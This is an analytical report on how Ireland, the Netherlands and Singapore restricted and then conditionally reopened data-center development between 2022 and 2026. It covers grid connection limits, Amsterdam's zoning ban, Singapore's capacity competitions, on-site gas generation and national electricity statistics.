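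In 2022, one local authority, South Dublin County Council, used its planning powers to ban new data centers until 2028. Its area includes large Google and Microsoft campuses. The national government ordered the council to reverse the ban, even though EirGrid would not supply new data centers in the region with power. The developer Echelon also challenged the ban in court. Micheál Martin, then prime minister, said there "can't be a moratorium" on digital infrastructure. At about the same time, Dublin City Council gave Amazon permission for two data centers next to an existing one.

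By 2024 the shortage was affecting customers. Users of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reported that they sometimes could not get the computing capacity they wanted from its Irish data centers, according to an extract from The Register in Slashdot's *Irish Power Crunch Could Be Prompting AWS To Ration Compute Resources*. The limits mainly affected servers with graphics processors, which run AI and use a lot of power. DCD's *AWS restricts data center access in Ireland amid power concerns* quotes one user who said that the Dublin sites were "maxed out power-wise" and that AWS directed customers to spare capacity in Sweden. These reports come from customers, and cloud companies everywhere were short of AI chips in those years, but a chip shortage alone would not explain why the user blamed power.

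Companies that rent out data-center space had the same complaint. In late 2024, Dermot Lahey, who runs data-center projects in Ireland for the American operator Digital Realty, told a reporter in an empty data hall that the "power moratorium" was greatly reducing the space the company could offer (ABC News, *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs*).

The best evidence of relocation concerns Amazon's own online shops. According to Cloud Computing News (2026), internal documents obtained by Business Insider describe a program to spread the shops' computing over more AWS regions. One plan was to move work out of Dublin, where a lack of power threatened expansion, to destinations including Frankfurt and Zaragoza in Spain. Amazon expected some of the moved services to cost more to run. The company confirmed the program exists but said some details were wrong or out of date.

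These documents connect a named company to the power problem in Dublin and to specific places elsewhere, which is rare in any of the three countries. But they describe moving computing work between data centers, which need not reduce capacity in Ireland, because Amazon could use the space left in Dublin for paying customers. The program also covers other large AWS regions, so Amazon had reasons to spread out that were unrelated to Ireland.

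When EirGrid surveyed companies at the CRU's request, they expressed interest in building another 6 GW of data centers in Ireland, which would double the current peak demand on the power system. This cannot measure how much the 2021 direction blocked, because companies can express interest without committing to build, and the figure covers the whole country and much of the AI boom.

### Does the slowdown show the limit taking effect late?

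The grid restrictions mostly did not cause the slowdown in data-center demand growth, at least up to 2025. The steepest drop in growth came in 2023, when the yearly rise in fourth-quarter demand fell from 176 to 93 MW. A developer who lost a connection in early 2022 would have needed one or two years to build and several more to fill the data halls, so few of the blocked data centers could have used much power by the end of 2023, even if EirGrid had approved them all.

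The unused contracts also suggest that the limit did not stop growth in Ireland as a whole. If it had, companies would have used most of the power they had reserved, but they were drawing 40% of it. EirGrid's overestimate for 2025 concerned sites that already had contracts, so those sites filled more slowly than expected for some reason other than the limit. Some of the slowdown may be a return to normal after 2022.

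Yet the total does not show differences between companies. Each contract is for a particular site, and a company that has used up its own allowance cannot use a competitor's. Some of the 1,400 unused megavolt-amperes may also be for halls that developers have not started to build, which cannot supply a customer who needs servers this year. The limit could therefore have restricted AWS by 2024 while other companies still had room to grow. The reports of rationing are consistent with this, as is the growth in physical capacity, which by KPMG's count roughly equalled the capacity already under construction in 2021.

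The loss is likely to be larger after 2025. If developers had eventually built half of the 2,000 MW they had applied for, and those sites had drawn 40% of their contracted capacity, as existing sites do, demand would be about 400 MW higher. That is almost as much as all the growth between 2021 and 2025. With normal building times, the first of these sites would have opened around 2024, and most of their demand would have come in the second half of the decade. National consumption can keep rising during that period as older sites use more of their contracted capacity, so the loss may never appear as a fall in the official figures.

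## The Netherlands limits hyperscale sites and Amsterdam closes to new applications, 2022–2026

While Ireland rationed grid connections, the Dutch government used planning law to restrict only the very largest data centers. It did so in response to one project, a 200 MW Meta campus on about 166 hectares in Zeewolde, a small municipality on reclaimed land east of Amsterdam. The municipal council approved a zoning plan for the campus in December 2021. At full power all year, the campus would have used about 1,750 GWh, nearly half of what all Dutch data centers used in 2021.

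Meta's plan for a data center in Zeewolde became a national controversy, partly because the state owned some of the land. On February 16, 2022, the planning minister banned new hyperscale sites in almost the whole country. Meta suspended the project in March, after a local party that opposed it won the municipal election and the Senate asked the government to delay it, and abandoned it that summer. Political opposition probably did more than the ban to stop the project, since Zeewolde's council had approved the plan two months before the ban began.

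### What the national rule covers

The minister used a preparatory decision, as Amsterdam had in 2019. A national preparatory decision lapses after nine months, so the minister issued a second in November 2022 and a third in August 2023, according to written government answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen*, 2026). A permanent decree replaced the third on January 1, 2024.

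The decree bans only new hyperscale data centers, defined as sites with more than 10 hectares of built floor area and at least 70 MW. Lawmakers deliberately left out sites that meet only one of these criteria, but municipalities and provinces can set stricter rules. Projects that already had permits could go ahead. The minister knew of no way to change or withdraw such a permit unless new legislation applied to it.

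Two areas are exempt, one in Het Hogeland, the municipality around the port of Eemshaven in the far north, and one in Hollands Kroon, which includes the village of Middenmeer, roughly 50 kilometers north of Amsterdam. Gemeente Amsterdam notes that a strategy agreed in 2019 had already named Eemshaven and Middenmeer as the places to expand hyperscale sites. The government therefore kept open the locations where it already wanted such sites and mainly ruled out new locations like Zeewolde.

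Google and Microsoft already ran data centers in the exempted areas, but outsiders cannot measure how much these have grown since 2022. Although European rules require operators to report their energy use, the Dutch government had told them they could leave out confidential figures, and both companies did, as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Klos* (2026) explains. From 2026 operators must report everything, but the government will not publish the confidential parts and does not plan to demand the missing figures for earlier years.

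In April 2024 Google announced a €600 million data center in the province of Groningen. It would count as capacity gained through the exemption only if it were in the exempted part of Het Hogeland, one of several municipalities in the province. Elsewhere in the province, the data center would have to stay under at least one of the two thresholds.

### Three towers in Amsterdam's port

The biggest project to fall outside the national rule is in Westpoort, Amsterdam's port area, where the British developer Pure DC is building three 85-meter towers and will lease them all to Microsoft. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that worked on the deal, reports that Pure DC bought the project from the investment firm Tikehau Capital in December 2025. Pure DC's *Pure Data Centres launches new Amsterdam data centre fully leased* (2025) puts the investment at more than €1 billion and the power supply at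 100 MVA, through a private substation. The site was still under construction when activists occupied it in November 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*).

Each tower has a 33 MW connection, so the site's 99 MW is well above the power threshold. But the minister put its built floor area at 2.2 hectares, far below the 10-hectare limit.

Critics say the developer designed the project to get around the ban. According to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*, the site escaped the ban because the developer had split it into three permits. Fahid Minhas, head of the property developers' association Neprom, told NVM Business' *Hoe de Nederlandse AI-infrastructuur met vallen en opstaan vorm krijgt* that the developer had used "clever tricks" (in translation) to stay under the criteria, with three towers on three separate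 connections.

The dates do not support this, because the original developer applied to build the three towers on December 3, 2019, and received the permit on November 6, 2020, more than a year before the national ban. Splitting the site also made no difference, because the minister added the three towers together and still got 2.2 hectares.

A better criticism is that the rule's area criterion takes little account of tall buildings. NVM Business gives the size of the complex as 100,000 square meters, or 10 hectares. This is compatible with the minister's figure if the minister counted the ground the towers cover and the magazine counted floor space. In that case, a developer who builds upward can exceed 70 MW many times over without coming near the area limit. The minister confirmed that the national rule would not stop the same project if a developer applied today, and the government has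 promised to study whether it needs further rules.

The towers' permit also came between two of Amsterdam's own restrictions. The developer applied during the one-year freeze of 2019 and received the permit about four months after the freeze lapsed, a month before the council adopted its 2020 policy.

Microsoft's site will have 78 MW of IT capacity, equal to about 7% of the 1,162 MW that Techzine's *Pure DC invests 1.2B to build Amsterdam's largest data center* reports opened in continental Europe in 2025. NVM Business expects the site to use 807 GWh a year, or 16% of what all Dutch data centers used in 2024. That assumes nearly full load around the clock, because 807 GWh a year is an average of 92 MW, which would cover 78 MW of computing equipment and another 18% for cooling and other overheads. Even at half that load, the site would add 8% to the national total. The magazine calls it the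 country's largest AI data center, but the government has no information about what Microsoft will run there.

### Amsterdam says "no, unless"

On November 8, 2023, Amsterdam's council froze new data centers and expansions for a second time. The city's executive could still make exceptions for existing projects that fitted the policy it was drafting (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The city published a draft zoning plan on December 28, 2023, and the council adopted the final version on June 12, 2025 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam*, 2025). The plan was due to take effect when the appeal period ended on July 31 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam*, 2025).

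The new plan covers the whole municipality and overrides the hundreds of older zoning plans that might still have allowed data centers. It bans any new or expanded data center with a gross floor area above 2,000 square meters and a connection above 5 MVA. Under what the city calls a "no, unless" approach, a project in one of the four established zones can still get a permit if the developer had applied, or had begun preliminary talks with the city, before December 28, 2023. The project must also meet national, provincial and city conditions. The deadline does not apply in Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022.

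The ban is far stricter than the national rule, and it would have stopped Microsoft's towers if their developer had first approached the city in 2024. But like the national rule, it applies only when a project exceeds both thresholds. Read literally, it would allow an operator to put very power-hungry AI equipment in a 1,900-square-meter hall, if the grid operator would supply the electricity.

Amsterdam's final data-center plan and policy contain no overall ceiling on growth, according to the city's reply to objections from the trade association and Equinix, *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). Descriptions of the policy often include a cut in the ceiling from 670 to 350 MVA, but that cut was in the November 2023 draft, which made the roughly 350 MVA of projects already under way the new maximum. The 350 MVA is only an estimate of what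 the remaining projects would add, and the real figure could be lower.

Even so, 350 MVA is a lot for a city that no longer accepts new data-center applications. At the draft's target PUE of 1.16, it would support about 300 MW of computing equipment, roughly half the capacity that brokers count in the Amsterdam market, which also includes Haarlemmermeer. If the 350 MVA estimate includes Microsoft's towers, they account for more than a quarter of it.

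### Does the closure end in 2030 or 2035?

Reports in April 2025 differed on when Amsterdam would reconsider its stop on new data centers. NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025) reported that the city would look at its options again in 2030. Computable quoted a letter in which Zita Pels, the alderman responsible, said that from 2035 the city could consider how much room to give data centers. Alexander Scholtes, the alderman for digital affairs, later told NVM Business that the building stop lasts until 2035.

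Amsterdam's ban is in the zoning plan, and the council set no end date when it adopted the ban. The policy for judging exceptions runs to 2030, but the ban continues after that unless the council changes it. In its reply to objectors, the city said it could consider renewed growth after the grid reinforcements in a plan called EVA 2035, so 2035 is a more accurate date for a review than 2030.

That review could also come later. In Gemeente Amsterdam, Liander and TenneT's *Ontwikkelingskader Elektriciteitsvoorziening Amsterdam 2035*, the head of the city's task force on grid congestion warns of growing shortages of materials and contractors. According to the city's policy, limiting data centers lets Liander leave out three substations and save about 21,000 square meters of land, which the city would rather use for things like housing. If Amsterdam reopened to data centers in 2035, it might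 then lack the substations to serve them.

### The projects that got through

The best-documented exception is Global Switch, which has been expanding its site in the west of the city under a master plan from 2013. The company told the council that it held planning rights for 65,900 square meters and up to 72 MVA, and was already building in phases. It wanted the city to exempt existing data centers from the ban altogether. The city refused, but agreed to let the company expand to the full 65,900 square meters through a special permit, because the application and talks predated the deadline.

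Global Switch therefore needed the city's permission for an expansion it had believed it was entitled to build, but it did not lose the capacity. Its director, René Olde Olthof, still called the closure irresponsible and told the newspaper Het Parool that such choices would wreck the ecosystem Europe needs to become independent of American technology.

| Project | Power | Floor area | Latest known status |
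|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft towers, Westpoort | 99 MW | 2.2 hectares | Under construction, November 2026 |
| Global Switch, full site | Up to 72 MVA | 6.6 hectares | Expansion awaiting a permit, January 2025 |
| Switch AMS3, expansion | From 10 to 30 MVA (requested) | – | Permit final by January 2025 |
| Equinix, Amsterdam Zuidoost | – | – | Permit granted, July 2026 |
| Goodman, Noord-Holland | 70 MVA (requested) | – | Refused a grid connection |

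The two largest sites exceed the national power threshold but are well under the area threshold, as each source measures area. No project in the table seems to have been reduced to just below the national limits. Global Switch's plan is nearly a decade older than the limits, and Goodman asked for 70 MVA, exactly where the power criterion begins. The area criterion matters more in a dense city because few developers could find 10 hectares there.

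Switch Datacenters came closest to being blocked. It asked Liander for more power on October 17, 2023, the day before TenneT announced that the provincial grid was full. It applied for a building permit on November 28, almost three weeks into the freeze. The city put the application on hold but later approved it.

Sources differ on how many projects the city let through. NL Times counted four applications still under the old rules in April 2025, whereas Scholtes cited six permits for new buildings, all granted before the stop. Both counts may be right, since a project with a permit no longer has a pending application. Scholtes regretted that the largest of these sites would go to a single American company, but said cities have no legal power to choose a data center's tenants.

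Since 2022, the province of Noord-Holland has allowed new data centers only on business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon. In July 2026, Switch nevertheless took a first step toward building a data center just outside Amsterdam, signing an agreement with Liander, the municipality of Uithoorn and dozens of greenhouse growers there. A trade magazine reported the agreement under the headline *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan* ("Switch Datacenters gets around building stop with greening plan") (van der Beek, 2026).

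On December 2, the province announced an exemption for a data center in neighboring Aalsmeer. The exemption lets the municipality continue with the permit application but does not yet allow construction, according to Provincie Noord-Holland's *Provincie verleent ontheffing voor datacenter in Aalsmeer* (2026). Neither project has added capacity so far.

### A permit without power

Grid capacity can limit a data center even after it has planning approval. Equinix received a construction permit for its new site in July 2026 but will build only a quarter of the data center until the grid can supply the rest (NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026)).

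Goodman, an Australian developer, asked the national grid operator, TenneT, for 70 MVA in Noord-Holland. TenneT refused because the grid would be full until at least 2033. Goodman then asked a court to order the connection and fine TenneT €500,000 for each day of delay. In *What a Dutch Lawsuit Reveals About Challenging Data Center Secrecy in Europe*, van Veen, Maslyka and Cath (2026) say they know of no other developer in Europe that has tried to force a national grid operator to connect it in this way. Their organizations supported TenneT in the appeal, so they are not neutral, but the case is good evidence that developers still wanted large sites near Amsterdam.

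Microsoft's towers have power because the developer reserved it early. The contract is not public, but the minister assumes that it dates from about 2019, when the developer applied for the building permit. Since April 2024, national rules have given housing and some other uses priority for scarce grid capacity. Commercial data centers get no priority and join the waiting list. In 2025, the list for the medium- and low-voltage grids had 14,044 requests from customers of all kinds, totaling 9.1 GW, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg* (2026).

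Operators argued that they could relieve the grid by building their own substations. The city replied that these substations would still draw on TenneT's high-voltage network, which is already overloaded. A private substation can save Liander some construction but does not add transmission capacity.

Amsterdam's closure has probably had little effect so far because the grid is full. The city itself questioned whether the market would have used the remaining room for growth when connections were so uncertain. Even without the ban, a newcomer in 2024 would have had to wait into the 2030s for a grid connection. The ban may begin to have an effect only when TenneT has capacity again, if the city is still refusing data centers by then.

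The property broker Savills also blames the moratorium for Amsterdam's fall in the European ranking. Its Dutch research head, Charlotte de Mos, told NVM Business that Amsterdam had been Europe's largest data-center hub in 2019, had lost first place to London in 2020 and was now third. The 2019 stop came too late to affect what opened in 2020, so it cannot explain why London overtook Amsterdam that year. The restrictions and the grid shortage, which de Mos also mentions, are more plausible causes of the later decline.

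### Large sites nearly double their electricity use

Electricity use by Dutch data centers kept rising throughout these restrictions. The table combines the two size classes published by Statistics Netherlands and converts the total into average demand.

| Year | Sites using at least 10 GWh (GWh) | Smaller sites (GWh) | Total (GWh) | Annual growth | Average demand (MW) | Share of Dutch electricity use |
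|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,295 | 358 | 1,653 | – | 189 | 1.5% |
| 2018 | 1,980 | 387 | 2,367 | 43% | 270 | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 2,382 | 365 | 2,747 | 16% | 314 | 2.4% |
| 2020 | 2,810 | 373 | 3,183 | 16% | 363 | 2.8% |
| 2021 | 3,394 | 336 | 3,730 | 17% | 426 | 3.3% |
| 2022 | 3,923 | 383 | 4,306 | 15% | 492 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 4,133 | 356 | 4,489 | 4% | 512 | 4.2% |
| 2024 (provisional) | 4,720 | 373 | 5,093 | 13% | 581 | 4.6% |

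Large sites account for practically all of the growth in electricity consumption. Their consumption rose by 98% between 2019 and 2024, while that of smaller sites barely changed. Total data-center consumption rose by 1,363 GWh from 2021 to 2024, the same amount as in the previous three years. Because the starting total was higher, the growth rate fell from 58% to 37%, which Statistics Netherlands describes as slightly slower growth.

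The number of large sites has held steady at about 45, so the average site must be using more electricity. In 2024 it used about 105 GWh, an average draw of 12 MW. If there were also 45 sites in 2021, the average site used about 75 GWh that year, or 8.6 MW.

Data on floor space support the same conclusion. By the trade association's count, floor space grew by only 5% between 2021 and 2023, while electricity use rose by 20%. Operators seem to have filled empty halls or installed equipment that draws more power per square meter. The city's policy describes the two growth rates as roughly equal, which these figures contradict. Comparing the two growth rates would be misleading if the association's figures left out much of the space at hyperscale sites.

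Companies can build new capacity while the number of sites stays constant. A company can add a building to an existing campus without increasing the count, and a new data center can replace one that closed. A small site also enters the group once its electricity use reaches 10 GWh. The statistics therefore can't separate new halls on existing campuses from heavier use of existing ones, and they don't show how much computing the electricity supported.

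The national figures also cannot show how well Amsterdam's restrictions worked, because most of the growth probably happened outside the city. Data centers' peak demand on Liander's grid in Amsterdam rose by only about 50 MW between 2010 and 2024, while their average demand nationwide rose by 268 MW in the last five of those years. Even if the city's entire increase came in those five years, it would be less than a fifth of the national growth. The Liander figure excludes sites connected directly to TenneT, which could raise Amsterdam's share. Unless those sites account for the difference, the rest of the growth must have come from places such as Haarlemmermeer and the hyperscale campuses at Eemshaven and Middenmeer, where the national rule still allowed it.

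The official totals are probably too low. They do not yet include electricity that data centers generate themselves or receive through private networks, according to a presentation by Otto Swertz, head of energy statistics at Statistics Netherlands (Swertz (2026), in *Digitalisering vs. verduurzaming*).

As of May 2026, Swertz's series ended with provisional figures for 2024. Operators had to report their 2025 consumption by May 15, but few had reported for 2024, and the reports now go only to the European Commission. Market data suggest consumption kept rising, because new supply in Amsterdam had picked up again by March 2026. Microsoft's towers will not add to the total until they open, several years after the national ban and Amsterdam's second freeze began.

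## Singapore and Ireland reopen on conditions, 2022–2026

Amsterdam is still closed to new applicants, but Singapore and Ireland have replaced their moratoria with conditions. Singapore's government holds competitions for a fixed amount of capacity. Ireland's energy regulator lets developers apply again if they bring their own power supply.

### Singapore's pilot competition

In July 2022, Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) and IMDA, the agency that regulates telecoms and media, opened their first competition to build or expand data centers, with proposals due by November 21 (EDB and IMDA, 2022). Each project had to reach a PUE of 1.3 or better at full load and earn the Platinum grade of Green Mark, Singapore's certificate for green buildings. The agencies then compared what else each company offered, such as plans to cut carbon emissions, better international data links and spending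 on local research.

Singapore's competition gave its government a say in who got the capacity, a power Amsterdam lacks. EDB and IMDA received more than 20 proposals. According to their *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023), they provisionally awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS and a consortium of the Australian operator AirTrunk and ByteDance. Analysts had expected at most three winners and 60 MW, according to *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* by the property news site Mingtiandi.

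Singapore's government does not seem to have wanted to win back the large projects that had gone to Johor. The agencies listed links to data centers abroad that would "complement Singapore's capacity" among the winners' strengths. DayOne, formerly GDS's international arm, is using its award to build 20 MW in Singapore, compared with about 473 MW at its Nusajaya campus in Johor. DayOne presents the Singapore site as the anchor of a regional strategy that also covers Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025).

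### A larger second call

When the agencies announced the pilot's winners in July 2023, they aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, or by January 2025, but did not do so until August 2026. In a May 2024 roadmap, the government promised at least 300 MW over the next few years and another 200 MW for operators that use green energy, according to EDB. The full 500 MW would add more than a third to the existing 1.4 GW, but the roadmap did not assign any of it to a company.

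| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 20, 2022 | December 1, 2025 |
| Winners announced | July 14, 2023 | August 21, 2026 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |
| Highest PUE allowed | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | A plan, with no minimum share | At least 50% |

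In Singapore's second data-centre call, EDB and IMDA offered at least 200 MW, and possibly more for projects with new kinds of green energy (*Launch of Second Data Centre*, 2025). They provisionally awarded 200 MW in four lots of 50 MW (*Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026).

All four sites will be on Jurong Island, an energy and chemicals center off Singapore's southwest coast. The government has set aside 20 hectares there for a data-center park with up to 700 MW of power, so the park could fit several more rounds of this size.

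The green-energy condition is probably the hardest to meet. The agencies give biomethane, low-carbon ammonia or hydrogen, fuel cells with carbon capture, and solar panels on building walls as examples of eligible sources. They do not mention renewable energy certificates, which DayOne is buying with its power to call its pilot site fully renewable. If the 200 MW is IT capacity and the 50% applies to energy, the four sites would need about 1,100 GWh of green energy a year at full load and a PUE of 1.25. That is about a third of the electricity that all of Singapore's data centers used in 2020.

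Koh (2026), in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, notes that all four winners already run several data centers in Singapore. The second call therefore brought in no new operators, whereas the pilot had let DayOne build its first site in the country. But all four rent out space, so the award may eventually help smaller customers who could no longer find space during the pause, unless large cloud or AI companies lease all the new capacity first.

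It is unclear how much of the roadmap's capacity remains to be allocated. IMDA's *Green DC Roadmap* sets a target of at least 300 MW in the near term, with more through green energy. The agencies did not specify in their announcements whether the second call's 200 MW counts toward the 300 MW or toward the additional green-energy capacity. They also keep a separate route, the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, for companies that promise "transformative and outsized" benefits to Singapore. They have given no capacity limit for it, so the competitions may not account for all new approvals.

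### Less than half the former pace

Singapore awarded 280 MW between July 2022 and August 2026, just under 70 MW a year, compared with about 154 MW a year before the pause. Fewer approvals per year and smaller projects contributed about equally to the decline. The government approved eight projects in four years, compared with 14 in the last five-year period it reported, and their average size fell from 55 MW to 35 MW. The 50 MW lots in the second call are close to the old average, so the small pilot awards account for the drop in size.

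The pace is unlikely to recover soon. EDB and IMDA plan to review the need for another call 18 to 24 months after the August 2026 awards. The pilot took a year from opening to award and the second call took almost nine months, so a third set of winners is unlikely before late 2028. Until then, the 200 MW averages at most about 90 MW a year, not counting any capacity the government approves through the separate scheme.

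Winners have also been slow to build. Equinix won 20 MW in July 2023 and expected to open its data center in the first quarter of 2027, three and a half years later, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment* (2024). DayOne broke ground in July 2025, two years after the award, and planned to open its first phase in 2026, so most of its delay came before construction. If the Jurong Island projects take as long as these two, they will open in late 2029 or early 2030.

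DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore lays the groundwork for smart data center growth* questioned whether 300 MW would make much difference when a single new data center can easily reach 100 MW. It cited a forecast by the research firm BMI that Singapore was unlikely to attract large-scale foreign investment, given the 2,500 MW under construction in neighboring markets. Foreign operators have won capacity in both calls, but only in small lots. Lack of interest does not explain the small lots, since the agencies rejected more than 16 proposals in each call.

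The slow pace is deliberate. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was adding capacity in a "disciplined and calibrated" way, according to CNA's *Tan Kiat How on growing capacity for data centres* (2026). Singapore has replaced its pause with a permanent limit on new capacity, set at less than half the earlier rate and on stricter terms.

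### Irish data centers turn to gas

Before Ireland's regulator wrote new rules, some developers planned to generate power on site with natural gas instead of taking it from the electricity grid. The government calls a data center "islanded" if it has no grid connection and runs mainly on fossil fuels burned on site.

In July 2022, the Irish government declared islanded data centers contrary to national policy. Eamon Ryan, then the climate minister, wrote to Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned network operator, telling it not to connect sites that would rely only on gas, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Irish government looks to close loophole on data centers*. But the company had already signed contracts with 11 data centers and considered itself "contractually obligated" to connect them, as the Irish Examiner's *Gas Networks Ireland will connect 11 data centres to gas grid* reported.

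The 11 contracts allow a combined maximum load of 2,100 MW of gas, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). Generators that turn 45% of that energy into electricity would produce about 950 MW. Gas Networks Ireland told the government in March 2025 that actual gas demand was only a fraction of the contracted amount, so the sites were generating far less than that. Peter Lantry, who runs Equinix in Ireland, said data centers often want gas for backup power.

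Very few data centers seem to have run entirely on gas. In October 2022, Gas Networks Ireland knew of none. By March 2023, one was doing so until its grid connection was ready, and eight of the 11 contracted sites had the option of running entirely on gas (Oireachtas, 2023). In January 2024, five sites had gas connections, but fewer than three were using any gas (Oireachtas, 2024). By mid-2025, seven had connections. Gas Networks Ireland does not record whether its customers also have grid power, so it could not count the sites without it.

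Press reports suggested a larger shift to on-site power than official sources did. The Irish Examiner described all 11 contracted sites as islanded, or off the electricity grid, but according to the Oireachtas, the government expected most of them to have grid connections too. Business Post's *Tech companies turn to fossil fuels to power Irish data centres* found that a growing number of data centers, including some of Microsoft's, generated all their electricity on site from fossil fuels. The official count in January 2024 allowed for at most two such sites using gas from the network.

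Some developers who failed to get grid power could not use gas either. Equinix had a gas contract but could not build the connection after its application for grid electricity failed. Gas Networks Ireland signed no new data-center contracts after July 2022, and 15 sites were waiting in June 2025.

Pure DC's campus in Dublin is the best-documented site to use its own power. In March 2026, the company announced a 110 MW on-site power system to run data centers there until the campus is fully connected to the grid (Pure DC, 2026). The system has three 30 MW energy centers, and the first two were due by the end of 2026, according to Power Technology's *Europe’s first 110MW data centre microgrid launches in Dublin* (2026). Batteries may account for the other 20 MW.

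Those two energy centers alone could supply 60 MW, close to the 73 MW growth in Irish data centers' demand in 2025. The official statistics rely on grid meters, which would not record electricity that a site generates for itself, so data centers' reported consumption could start to understate their growth. The effect is probably small so far.

### Ireland's rules of December 2025

On December 12, 2025, Ireland's utilities regulator, the CRU, replaced its 2021 direction with a policy that sets fixed requirements based on connection size.

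| Connection requested | Power supply required | Renewable electricity required |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | On-site generator that covers the full connection | 80% of annual use |
| 10 MVA or more | Separately connected power plant or storage, on site or nearby, that covers the full connection | 80% of annual use |

The power plant must be new and cannot serve only as backup. It must sell into the wholesale electricity market, and for sites of 10 MVA or more, EirGrid decides when it runs, according to *Storm in a DCCOPP*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Storage can also meet the requirement. "Nearby" refers to position on the network, not distance, and several data centers may share a plant, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). A data center cannot open or increase its load until the matching plant is ready.

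The renewable electricity must come from new projects in Ireland without state support. CRU gives developers six years from the day the data center first receives power to meet this requirement. If they miss the target, EirGrid can reduce the data center's connection or end its contract.

The CRU counts only the share of a power plant's output that grid planners can rely on in a shortage. If that share were 85%, the developer of a hypothetical 100 MVA data center would need a plant of about 118 MW. If the data center drew 60 MW on average, 80% of its annual use would be about 420 GWh. Supplying that would take a wind farm of about 160 MW, assuming it averaged 30% of its maximum output over the year. The developer could then build a somewhat smaller plant, because the rules give partial credit for the wind farm.

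Developers can recover some of the cost by selling the plant's electricity, and they avoid the emergency power cuts imposed on other large users. But the plant may be hard to finance. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, another law firm's guide, points out that these plants can get only one-year contracts for being available in a shortage, whereas new plants normally get ten-year contracts. EAI (2026), a paper from the electricity industry's trade association, observes that the policy shifts some responsibility for a secure power supply from central planners to individual users.

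The policy is also likely to increase demand for gas, since a gas plant can run whenever EirGrid needs it. By September 2026, 17 planned data centers had applied for gas connections. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports the CRU's estimate that these data centers would use as much gas as six large power stations. If each station produces 500 MW, that gas could generate about 3,000 MW of electricity, more than the total capacity contracted to data centers on the Irish grid.

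Gas Networks Ireland expects the network to cope with these sites in a normal winter. But in severe cold, Ireland could lack 9% to 18% of the gas it needs within six or seven years, according to Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules*. The CRU has therefore proposed that large new industrial users accept interruptions in return for cheaper gas. It would exempt plants that sell into the electricity market, including those the new policy requires for data centers, so the interruptions would affect sites that burn gas only for their own use.

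### Why Dublin remains closed

The CRU requires any sizable data center to bring a power plant, but in Dublin this would worsen the grid's short-circuit problem. EirGrid's May 2026 overview of constrained areas therefore calls greater Dublin "fully constrained". Generators there cannot connect to the 110- and 220-kilovolt networks until EirGrid has built far more of the 400-kilovolt network. Some of that work is about to start and other parts are still in planning, but the overview gives no completion date.

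An industry lobbyist argued in October 2026 that the government could fix data centers' problems with the "stroke of a pen", according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). Dropping the requirement for a power plant would remove EirGrid's main stated reason for closing Dublin to new data centers, but it would leave Ireland with more demand and no matching supply. EirGrid also expects large new loads to overload lines and transformers in and around the city.

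Data centers under 1 MVA do not need a power plant, so they avoid the short-circuit problem. They still need network capacity, and it would take 100 of them to match one ordinary campus.

EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 MW on the 220-kilovolt network around each of Galway, Limerick and Cork. Together, that 150 to 300 MW is at most 5% of the 6 GW that companies say they want to build in Ireland. Many of the substations already have years of other work ahead of them, and EirGrid advises developers to assume that these substations cannot take new connections until the mid-2030s. The capacity could be larger if developers connect wind or solar farms at the same point as the data center.

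Even if developers get all 300 MW, national demand will rise only modestly. If the new western sites use about 40% of their contracted capacity, as existing sites do, they will add 60 to 120 MW of demand, roughly what data centers across Ireland now add in 12 to 18 months. Hannah Daly of University College Cork briefed a parliamentary committee on the energy use and emissions that would result if the policy led to 5.8 GW of new capacity, according to UCC's *Hannah Daly speaks at Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The grid cannot support nearly that much without major new lines.

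EirGrid has also made new capacity conditional on the industry solving a technical problem. When the grid's voltage fluctuates, existing data centers sometimes cut their demand so abruptly that they unbalance the whole system. EirGrid warns that AI data centers, whose demand can swing up and down, may pose another risk to such a small grid.

In the longer term, the Irish government wants to plan sites and power lines together. Its action plan for large energy users, published in January 2026, supports "green energy parks" near renewable power, mainly from 2030 on. EirGrid expects lines for offshore wind farms on the south coast to create more room for data centers.

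### No connections under the new policy yet

No data center is known to have connected under the new policy, and EirGrid's timetable makes a connection before 2027 very unlikely. EirGrid published its application process on May 20, 2026, almost two months after the CRU's deadline. At its standard processing times, the first offers would arrive between January and November 2027, depending on how far along the developer's power plant is. Projects below 20 MVA apply to ESB Networks instead, according to *New data centre connection rules* (2026) by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

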